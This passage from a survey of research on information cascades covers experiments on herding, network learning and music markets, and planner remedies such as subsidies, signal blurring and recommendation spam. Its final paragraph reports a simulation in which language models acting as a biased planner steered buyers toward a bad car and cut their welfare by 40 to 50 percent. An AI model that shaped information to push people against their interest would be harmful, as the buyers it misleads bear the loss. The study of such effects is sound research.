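In this version, people earned far less by watching others than they would have by entering their own number. The best correction would have been to shrink what they took from others by 98 percent. According to Eyster and colleagues, no earlier experiment had found a setting in which the chance to learn from others harms people on average. About 35 percent of participants correctly subtracted earlier entries in the third period, where the need for it is easiest to see, but only about 10 percent did so in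 later periods.

Having four people act at a time is closer to many real settings than a single line is. Eyster and colleagues mention students who rate a course at the end of each term and farmers who choose every spring how to plant their fields. But adding numbers is an unusual way to learn from people. Participants might notice repetition more easily in a conversation, or the simple arithmetic might have made it more obvious than it is in ordinary life.

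People also fail to go against the majority when a minority may be better informed. In Callander and Hörner's restaurant example, a lone diner may know something that three others don't. Eyster and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Brunner and Goeree in which participants did not follow the minority when they should have.

### Both errors in the same people

People can trust their own signals too much and also read too much into the crowd by double counting earlier information. Double counting becomes serious when the latest choice no longer summarises all the others. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), participants moved one at a time and stated how much they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and all earlier statements. Their behaviour fitted a model in which people overrate their own signals, but not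 one in which they double count. Likewise, in the first version of Eyster and colleagues' game, most people who moved one at a time avoided double counting.

The same person can make both errors, because they matter at different crowd sizes. Suppose someone in the urn game has a signal that is right two thirds of the time, and counts it as two and a half signals and each earlier choice as one. After two people have chosen the same urn, this person still follows a signal for the other urn, although they should join the cascade. After twenty people have chosen the same urn, this person thinks those choices contain the evidence of twenty signals, but if everyone joins at a lead of three, the choices contain the evidence of only three.

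Double counting is harmful when someone much better informed arrives. An expert whose own evidence is worth five signals is right 97 percent of the time and ought to go against the crowd. An expert who double counts gives way to the crowd instead, so the person most likely to correct the cascade joins it. Eyster and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer with a consistent result. Experts with very precise private information tended to lose out when a sufficiently large crowd of less well-informed people disagreed with them.

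The results of long urn games are harder to interpret. In Goeree and colleagues' model, cascades become less likely to break the longer they last. This would happen if people simply counted heads, but it should also happen if they reason correctly, because when people sometimes break cascades, a long unbroken run is stronger evidence than a short one.

### When the same people meet again

Agranov and colleagues found that groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants saw only each other's actions. They also studied groups in which everyone saw the same public data and some participants could see the others' choices. Those choices contained no additional information, so rational people would have done equally well without them. But participants who saw them chose the best action more often than those who saw only the data. People who misinterpret data can apparently use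 others' choices to check their own reasoning, a benefit of imitation that the theory leaves out.

This is a reason to watch others even when the crowd has no private knowledge to pass on. The urn game leaves out this benefit because everyone can easily interpret their own signal, so it may make social learning look worse than it is.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri's *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* reports experiments on how people reason when they can see only some of the others' guesses. The participants were 665 villagers in India in 2011 and 350 university students in Mexico City in 2017. Each participant belonged to a network of seven whose shape everyone knew, received one private signal about a state with two possible values, and guessed the state. In each later round, participants saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

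The researchers compared two ways of reasoning. Bayesian participants work out what they can learn from their neighbours' guesses, allowing that some neighbours may reason more simply. DeGroot participants follow the majority of their neighbours' latest guesses. They are named after the statistician whose averaging rule Golub and Jackson studied.

The difference matters most in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group of people who each have more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose three friends all know one another, and each also knows one outsider. If all three follow the majority and agree on a guess, they never change their minds, however much evidence accumulates in the rest of the network, because each has at most one contact who disagrees. If signals are 70 percent accurate, all three start with misleading signals 2.7 percent of the time. In a very large network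 made up of such groups, at least 2.7 percent of people would therefore be stuck with the wrong answer from the first round.

The experiment used networks designed to make the two ways of reasoning easy to tell apart. The table shows how often participants acted in ways that would be wrong if everyone were Bayesian.

| What participants did | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with a wrong guess because their clan agreed on it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
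| Failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacted to neighbours after learning what most initial signals had said | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacted to a neighbour who saw nothing they didn't see | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The first two behaviours can make sense for someone who suspects that others are reasoning badly, but the last two can't, because the neighbour has nothing new to offer regardless of how they reason. Students also showed the last two more often than not, so people who reason well enough to leave a wrong consensus may still pay attention to repetition.

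Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students were Bayesian. These estimates are imprecise because each network had only seven people. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no villagers being Bayesian, and with anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent of the students being Bayesian. The two groups differed in country, year and setting as well as education, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

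Earlier laboratory work had suggested that network size matters. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite one experiment in which three people's guesses were consistent with Bayesian reasoning, and another in which four people's final estimates reflected double counting. As networks grow, it rapidly becomes harder to trace each piece of information to its source.

Friendships among a person's friends have opposite effects on people who are perfectly rational and people who follow the majority. On Dasaratha and He's campuses, these ties helped perfectly rational students correct for shared sources. Among people who follow the majority, they create clans. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that villages may be especially prone to this, because people who rely on each other for loans and insurance often form tight groups.

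More links can make social learning less accurate even without clans. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, participants took turns guessing a hidden state after seeing a private signal and some predecessors' guesses. Social learning improved accuracy over what participants could have achieved alone, and the improvement was twice as large in sparse networks as in dense ones. Double counting, which gets worse in denser networks, would explain this.

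The result is hard to explain if people are rational, but not necessarily impossible, because rational people can also benefit from seeing less, as with Sgroi's guinea pigs. The case for double counting therefore depends on both the direction of the effect and how its size compares with what rational models predict.

### Telling a cascade from a shared reason

Outside the laboratory, doctors in a hospital may prescribe the same drug because they copied one another, because they all read the same trial, or because their patients have the same needs. Prescription records look the same in each case.

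Cascades are especially hard to identify because a person is in one only if they would have made the same choice with a different signal, and in the field people receive only one. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, used a technique that is available only in the laboratory. Signals varied in strength, and before seeing their own, participants had to state how strong it would need to be for them to choose one action over the other. Only someone who would not be swayed by any possible signal is in a cascade.

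Field researchers have no such record of what people would have done, so they look for patterns that copying would produce and the other explanations wouldn't. People with less information of their own should copy more, as the new students did at the food stands Fishman and colleagues studied. Otherwise identical groups should also settle on different choices.

### Songs in parallel worlds

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the second prediction on more than 14,000 visitors to an online music market they had set up. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site sent the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

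All eight worlds offered the same songs to the same kind of visitors, yet a song's success varied considerably between them, which would be unlikely if popularity depended only on quality and taste. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who saw no download counts. Both the variation between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs were larger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently finished first in one world and 40th in another.

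The best songs, judged by how often independent visitors downloaded them, still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could do well or badly. Visitors could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it, so they could check the crowd's judgment for themselves, unlike the diners in the restaurant example.

This is the clearest evidence outside the urn games that early chance events can decide what a group chooses. It is weaker evidence of cascades. Visitors may have taken a high count as a sign of quality, but they may also have wanted to know what other people were listening to, or noticed the popular songs first. Nobody can say which songs were the correct choice, so the number of mistakes is unknown.

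Salganik and Watts came closer to measuring the harm to later decision-makers in a second experiment in 2008, with more than 12,000 visitors. They inverted the songs' popularity ranking, then let it change as visitors made their choices. Most songs kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best ones eventually recovered. Visitors downloaded fewer songs overall than in an undistorted market, which suggests they found fewer they liked.

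### When knowing what is popular helps

In an experiment published in 2009, Cai, Chen and Fang separated the effect of learning what other diners order from the effect of simply noticing a dish. Some tables in a Beijing restaurant chain had a display of the five most popular dishes, others had a display of five dishes with no claim about their popularity, and the rest had no display. Orders for the top five dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent when diners could see that they were popular. Displaying dishes without that information made no significant difference.

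Diners didn't need to eat the same thing as strangers at other tables, so a benefit from matching others is an unlikely explanation. There was modest evidence that infrequent customers responded more, as they should if they were trying to learn what was good. Diners who saw the popularity ranking said they enjoyed their meal more, while the plain list of dishes had no such effect.

Social learning therefore seems to have left people better off in this setting. But the display showed a past ranking that the diners' orders did not update during the meal. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one round of imitation, but not whether the ranking would have become less reliable if the restaurant had kept revising it using orders the ranking had encouraged.

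Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, ran the urn game with students and with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who watch other people's choices for a living. As in the usual version of the game, the experimenter knew every participant's signal. Over more than 1,500 decisions, the traders were better than the students at judging the quality of the information in earlier choices. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that the traders also followed the incorrect actions of others instead of their own signals.

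A wrong cascade costs a trader in the urn game a small sum, but the same survey cites settings with more at stake. In field experiments on hiring, employers treated long unemployment as a bad sign, apparently because they inferred that other employers had already turned the applicant down. In the 2004 Democratic primaries for the US presidency, John Kerry's early victories led later voters to support him. But early winners also attract money and press coverage, and voters may prefer a candidate who can win, so political momentum has more possible causes than diners' choice of a dish.

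### Refused kidneys

The most harmful example concerns kidneys from dead donors. In the United States, patients on a waiting list are offered the same kidney in turn, so those further down can infer that the patients ahead of them refused it. Zhang's 2010 study found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, this led patients to turn down good kidneys.

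Suppose half of all kidneys are good, and patients who act on their own information refuse 40 percent of the good ones, perhaps because of a poor match, and 80 percent of the bad ones. One such refusal lowers the chance that a kidney is good from 50 to 33 percent, and five independent refusals lower it to 3 percent. If the first patient refused and the next four merely copied that decision, the chance is still 33 percent, but a sixth patient who sees only the five refusals cannot tell the two cases apart.

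Unlike diners and music listeners, patients offered a donated kidney face a choice quite similar to the one in the theory. They decide in a fixed order, see what earlier patients did but not why, and gain nothing from making the same choice as others. The main difficulty is that every doctor in the queue can see the same medical facts about the donor, so many refusals in a row may mean only that the kidney looked bad to all of them. Researchers have to account for everything the doctors knew, because any shared information missing from the data will look like learning from others.

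Zhang estimated a model of how patients draw conclusions from earlier patients' refusals of a kidney, and used it to simulate what would have happened if they had known the reasons for each refusal. In the simulation, patients made better use of the available kidneys, because a refusal over a poor match no longer counted against the kidney for the next patient. The size of this gain depends on how well the model describes patients' reasoning. If patients double count, as many participants in Eyster and colleagues' game did, a long run of refusals would do more harm than a rational model implies.

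## Subsidies, selective disclosure and prices as remedies

The most direct remedy for a cascade is to let people share their private signals, for example by telling patients why others refused a kidney. Often nobody can arrange this. But a health authority, website operator or market maker that sees everyone's actions can still change the payoffs of those actions, choose what people learn before they act, or adjust prices.

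### Paying people to dissent

Brandl and colleagues study a planner who sees all past actions but no signals. For each person, the planner decides how much to reveal about earlier actions and may offer a payment for taking one of the two actions, but never fines anyone. A correct choice is worth 1 to the person who makes it. The payment is always below 1, because a larger one would lead everyone to take that action regardless of their signal. The planner aims for efficient learning, meaning a finite average number of mistakes.

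When private beliefs are uniform, learning is inefficient without a planner. If the social belief in H has reached 99 percent in this case, a person rejects only if their private belief in H is below 1 percent. This happens 2 percent of the time if H is false and 0.01 percent of the time if H is true.

If the planner now offers 0.5 for rejecting, people reject when their private belief is below about 2.9 percent. This happens 5.8 percent of the time if the crowd is wrong and 0.09 percent if it is right, so people break from a wrong herd about three times as often as before. The average payment is only 0.0007 per person, because nearly everyone still adopts and collects nothing.

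### Why a finite budget fails

The crowd has to make mistakes to learn. Without payments, at a social belief of 99 percent, each adoption raises the log-odds of H by about 0.02 and has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The crowd therefore makes about half a mistake, on average, for each unit of log-odds it gains. At 99.9 percent, both numbers are ten times smaller, so the ratio is the same. Mistakes die out only if the log-odds grow without limit, and at half a mistake per unit the total is infinite. When strong signals are more common (an exponent α below 1), the number of mistakes per unit falls as the crowd grows more confident, and the total is finite.

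An offer of 0.5 cuts the loss to about a sixth of a mistake per unit. Any fixed offer below 1 likewise divides the loss by a constant, so an infinite total stays infinite.

The planner therefore has to raise the offers as the crowd becomes more confident, and the offers make that confidence grow faster. Adopting despite a payment for rejecting is stronger evidence for H than adopting without one. At 99 percent confidence, the offer of 0.5 makes each adoption raise the log-odds by 0.06 instead of 0.02. The crowd soon becomes so confident that the same offer hardly changes anyone's choice.

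Brandl and colleagues proved that if α is 1 or more, learning remains inefficient unless the offers repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the planner reveals about past actions. The sum of these offers is infinite because a herd never ends. The obstacle is that people choose in their own interest, since a planner who dictated behaviour would need no money.

It follows that, for signals of this kind, a planner who can't use payments can't make learning efficient by choosing what people see. Rosenberg and Vieille had left this question open. People who receive precise information about earlier actions rely on it, so their own actions reveal little about their private signals. People who receive vague information reveal more but make more mistakes.

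Hiding some actions can reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose one person in a hundred receives proof of the true state and the others have signals that are right two thirds of the time. Person 1 might have proof, so everyone copies person 1 until someone receives proof to the contrary. Person 1 is wrong about a third of the time, and a wrong herd lasts for about a hundred people, so there are about 33 mistakes on average. If the planner hides person 1's choice from person 2, person 3 sees two independent choices. This lowers the chance of a wrong herd to about 26 percent and the average number of mistakes to about 26.

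### Offers that almost nobody collects

Only the total amount offered has to be infinite. Brandl and colleagues also proved that, even if everyone sees all earlier actions, the planner can make learning efficient while keeping the total actually paid arbitrarily small.

For uniform beliefs, a scheme of this kind is easy to write down. If x is the probability that the crowd is wrong, the planner offers

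$$\frac{1}{1+2\sqrt{x}}$$

for the unpopular action. People then dissent when their private belief in the popular action is below √x instead of x.

| Social belief in H | Offer for rejecting | Chance of a rejection if the crowd is wrong, without the offer | With the offer | Average payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.83 | 2.0% | 19% | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 6.2% | 0.001 |
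| 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.0001 |

The offers approach 1, but the average payment shrinks towards zero, because the crowd is usually right and, when it is, few people have signals strong enough to make them dissent even for money. The expected number of mistakes per unit of log-odds gained now falls as the crowd grows more confident, from about 0.09 at 99 percent confidence to 0.01 at 99.99 percent, so the expected total number of mistakes is finite.

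If the planner starts making offers once the social belief passes 99 percent, the payments to an endless line of people total roughly a tenth of the value of one correct decision. Starting at 99.99 percent reduces the total to about a hundredth of that value. Starting later also lets wrong herds continue longer before the planner intervenes, so people make more mistakes, though the average number is still finite.

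The planner must still be able to pay each person almost the full value of a correct decision, and people must believe that it can. A health authority with a small fixed fund might expect to spend hardly any of it, but its offers would stop being credible as the line grew. It would also have to know the social belief and the distribution of signals to set the offers.

The impossibility result covers only payments that depend on what the planner has told the person. It doesn't cover Smith and colleagues' rewards, which also depend on what the next person does. It doesn't cover normally distributed signals either, although Brandl and colleagues conjecture that it extends to them.

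### Blurring signals

A regulator might instead change people's signals. In *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers (2024) let a regulator garble (make less informative) some people's signals, for example by filtering the sources those people can consult. Everyone knows the regulator's rule and sees all earlier actions.

Blurring can help because a cascade is only as reliable as the evidence behind it when it starts. Suppose a private signal either raises the probability of H from 50 to 90 percent or lowers it to 33 percent. A good signal multiplies the odds of H by nine, while a bad one only halves them. The first person with a good signal usually starts an adoption cascade, because a single bad signal can't then outweigh it. If that person goes first, the crowd's odds stay at 9 to 1. Overall, the crowd ends up right 88.7 percent of the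 time.

The regulator can do better by showing most people only a faint version of their signal, so that the social belief moves in small steps. If the odds of H rise to just under 2 to 1, the last point at which a bad signal can still change a person's choice, the regulator lets one person see a full signal. A good signal then raises the odds to nearly 18 to 1. If the odds instead fall to just under 9 to 1 against H, the regulator again shows one person a full signal, and a bad one takes the odds to nearly 18 to 1 against. Either way, the crowd is right about 94.7 percent of the time.

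For signals of any kind, the best the regulator can do depends on a quantity that Arieli and colleagues call the width. Divide signals into a low group and a high group, and measure how far apart the average beliefs of the two groups are in log-odds. The width W is the largest gap that any such division can produce, and the highest probability of a correct herd is

$$\frac{e^{W}}{1+e^{W}}.$$

In the example, W is the logarithm of 18. The formula also gives an upper limit on how often a crowd can be right without a regulator, since a regulator could always leave the signals unchanged.

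The benefit of blurring depends heavily on the distribution of signals. If private beliefs are spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent, the crowd is right 90 percent of the time with or without blurring. In the binary model with a signal accuracy of 0.7, blurring can raise the crowd's accuracy to at most 84.5 percent, which it reaches anyway if indifferent people follow their own signals. But if signals can be arbitrarily strong for one state and are always weak for the other, a crowd may do hardly better than guessing without blurring, yet can be right almost every time with it.

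The regulator doesn't need to observe people's actions. A schedule fixed in advance that occasionally gives one person a strong signal and everyone else a faint one comes as close to the limit as a policy that responds to each action. But most people on such a schedule learn almost nothing from their own signals, and the result covers only how well late deciders do. People also still act selfishly, and no amount of blurring can match the 92.7 percent that a planner gets in the simple binary model by making people follow their signals until the lead reaches three.

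### Recommending what nobody has tried

Websites that collect reviews know how past choices turned out and can decide what to tell each user, so they may help when nobody wants to be the one to try a doubtful option. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, work out the best policy for a system in which users arrive one after another and choose between options of unknown value. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, give a simpler scheme that achieves much the same result when there are many users.

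Suppose there are two options, A and B. The value of A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The value of B is 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The system learns an option's value after one trial, but users don't see the results or one another's choices.

1. The system recommends A to person 1, who is happy to take it.
2. It recommends B to person 2 if A turned out to be worth less than 0.9. Someone who receives this recommendation infers that A is worth 0.45 on average, the same as B, and so is willing to follow it.
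3. It recommends B to person 3 if A turned out to be worth less than 0.45 or more than 0.9. Given that recommendation, A is worth 0.36 on average, so person 3 prefers B.
4. Everyone after that gets a recommendation for the better option.

Whatever A is worth, either person 2 or person 3 tries B, so late users receive 0.725 on average. If the system had published A's value instead, nobody would have tried B when A was worth more than 0.45, and late users would have received only 0.657 on average. The scheme works because a recommendation for B might mean that A was bad. This must be the reason often enough to make the recommendation worth following, since the system sometimes recommends B only to test it.

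This breaks down when users can see one another's choices. If person 3 sees that person 2 chose A, they know that A is worth at least 0.9 and will ignore a recommendation for B. Bahar and colleagues found that such schemes can fail even if each person sees only the choice made just before theirs. They also designed a scheme that survives limited visibility. It works in large populations of N people if at most N^β of them can see more than N^α others, where 2α + β is below 1. With both exponents at 0.3, a population of a million could have 63 people who each see more than 63 others. If everyone can see everyone else's choices, no scheme gets close to the best outcome.

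### How often a system can send people to untested options

Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, study a film site that sometimes recommends films about which it has received no information. They call these recommendations spam and ask how many a site can send before users stop believing it.

Suppose 45 of 100 new films are good and the site already knows five of the good ones. Watching a good film is worth 1, watching a bad one is worth 0, and the time it takes is worth 0.5, so people watch only if the film is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The site recommends the five known films to everybody and each of the other 95 to a random share of users. Users will follow the recommendations only if that share is at most one third. At one third, a user gets recommendations for the five known films and, on average, about 32 others, of which about 13 are good. In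 total, 18.3 of the 36.7 recommended films are good, which is exactly half.

At this limit, the first group of users gains nothing from the recommendations, since the films they watch are worth exactly what they cost. If the chance that the site discovers a good film equals the share of people who watched it, the site then has 18.3 known good films instead of five, and each user in the second group gains 9.2 instead of 2.5. The policy therefore raises total welfare if the second group's welfare counts for more than 37.5 percent of the first group's.

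The limit depends on how much the site knows. If it knew of one good film out of the same 45, it could recommend each of the others to 9 percent of users, and if it knew of ten, to half of users. A site that knows nothing can't send anyone to an untested film. The best policy is therefore to send very little spam at first, send more as genuine good news makes recommendations credible, and stop if good news fails to come and the product begins to look poor.

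The method has other limits. When everyone sees the same rating, the site can't tell different users different things, so testing goes more slowly on average. Users who can wait would rather let others test. In that case, the site does best to recommend nothing for a while after a release, then send many recommendations in a short burst, then fewer and fewer. If people's costs differ and the site can't see them, complete honesty may be best. Che and Hörner also assume that the site can commit to a limit on spam, but users can't easily check that it keeps to it.

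### Prices that follow the crowd

Hayek saw prices that respond to what people do as a way to use scattered knowledge. In Avery and Zemsky (1998), *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, such prices prevent herding as long as traders' private information concerns only how an event affects an asset's value.

Suppose an asset is worth 1 in state H and 0 in state L, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and the price always equals the social belief in H. After two purchases the price is 0.845. In the simple binary model, the third person would adopt regardless of their signal. With this price, a third person with an ℓ signal thinks the asset is worth 0.7 and sells, while one with an h signal thinks it is worth 0.927 and buys. Everyone's action therefore reveals their signal, and the price converges to the asset's true value.

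In standard models, a market maker quotes one price for buyers and a slightly lower one for sellers, because a purchase is good news about the asset. The models also include people who trade for reasons unrelated to information, such as a need for cash. Without them, the market maker could only lose to better-informed traders, so it would quote prices at which nobody gained from trading. Trades unrelated to information add noise, which slows learning but doesn't stop it.

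Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns if traders are also unsure whether the event has happened. This herding need not distort prices, because market makers know that trades made during a herd reveal little. Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that herding can arise under less unusual conditions than economists had concluded from Avery and Zemsky's article. It can arise whenever an asset has at least three possible values and some traders have information that makes extreme values more likely than moderate ones.

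Suppose a bank has failed, and a competitor's shares are worth 0 if the competitor fails too, 1 if it is unaffected and 2 if it wins the failed bank's customers. The three values are equally likely, so the price is 1. A trader has a signal that occurs with probability 0.6 if the value is 0, 0.2 if it is 1, and 0.5 if it is 2. Given this signal, the expected value of the shares is about 0.92, so the trader sells.

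Now suppose a run of purchases lowers the chance of failure to 2 percent and leaves the other two values equally likely. The price rises to 1.47. The trader's signal favours a value of 2 over 1, so the shares are now worth 1.66 to them, and they buy. They have switched from selling to buying because others bought, even though the price rose by almost half.

This kind of herd hides information only temporarily, because other traders still act on their signals and the price converges to the true value. But Park and Sabourian show, under a common assumption about signals, that prices respond more strongly to each trade during a herd than they would if traders couldn't learn from one another. The gap between buying and selling prices is also wider.

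Learning does stop if people have reasons not to trade on what they know. Suppose every trade in the simple example costs 0.05. Once the price reaches 0.967, a trader with an ℓ would gain only 0.04 by selling, and one with an h only 0.02 by buying. Neither trades, so the price stays at 0.967, with a 3.3 percent chance that the asset is worthless. Park and Sabourian cite a 1998 model by Lee in which such costs keep traders out only temporarily, and the price jumps when they all come back at once. They also cite models in which traders follow the crowd to protect their reputations, or value an asset for private reasons that eventually outweigh their information about it.

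### When crowding drives people away

Crowding, as in a full restaurant, has much the same effect as a rising price. In *Congested Observational Learning* (2014), Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues studied people whose payoff from an option falls as more of their predecessors choose it. If crowding can become bad enough to outweigh any belief about which option is better, no herd can last. When someone avoids the popular option, their choice may reveal their private signal.

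Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time, that a meal is worth 1 at the better restaurant and 0 at the other, and that each diner already in a restaurant lowers the value of a meal there by 0.1. If the first two diners choose A, the next two do too, whatever their signals. A fifth diner with a signal for B expects a meal at A to be worth 0.4 more than one at B before crowding. The four diners at A lower its value by 0.4, so the fifth diner is indifferent and follows the signal to B. With a signal for A, the fifth diner would choose A, so choices depend on private signals again and the cascade ends without any outside news.

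If the cost per extra diner is 0.9, crowding stops diners from learning instead. Once signals favour A by two, diners go to A when the two restaurants are equally full and to B when A has one more diner, whatever their own signals. They therefore alternate between the restaurants forever. Every diner is in a cascade, although an observer would see no herd. In the 2012 version of the paper, Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues found that crowding can either raise or lower the share of people who choose the better option.

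### Who controls the remedy

Most of these remedies assume somebody who wants people to choose correctly, but a seller with the same tools would want them to buy. Arieli and colleagues also consider a regulator who wants everyone to adopt, whether or not adopting is right. Suppose adopting has a 40 percent chance of being right and signals are 70 percent accurate. With no regulator, the crowd ends up adopting 32 percent of the time and is right 78 percent of the time. A biased regulator who watches the actions can get the crowd to adopt up to 71 percent of the time by blurring signals, cutting off information as soon as the social belief in H rises just above one half. The crowd is then right 60 percent of the time, as often as if everyone had rejected without looking at any signals. This regulator does need to watch what people do, since a schedule fixed in advance works less well.

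*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) compares an altruistic planner with a biased one when either can pay to change the accuracy of each person's signal, and everyone knows the accuracy chosen. When the crowd is unsure, the altruistic planner pays for perfect signals if they are affordable. When the crowd leans further towards one action, this planner buys just enough accuracy for a contrary signal to change the person's mind, so that the person's action still reveals information. At a social belief of 75 percent, that means an accuracy of 75 percent. When the crowd is nearly certain, the altruistic planner stops paying. The biased planner prefers one action and pays for better signals mainly when the crowd is about to settle on the other, hoping that a signal will point towards the preferred one. Once the crowd leans far enough towards the preferred action, this planner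 makes signals slightly too weak to change anyone's mind, and everybody takes that action from then on.

Arghal and colleagues also simulated the model, using large language models (AI systems that produce text) to play the planner and the buyers of a new car, and to write the messages each buyer received. The planners' choices were mostly close to the theoretical optimum. When the car was bad and the planner wanted people to buy it, buyers' total welfare was 40 to 50 percent lower than with no planner, even though the planner could neither lie nor conceal how accurate the messages were. The simulated buyers overreacted to messages that contradicted their beliefs, so they ignored their messages only after a stronger consensus than the theory predicts. Arghal and colleagues had no data on human buyers for comparison.
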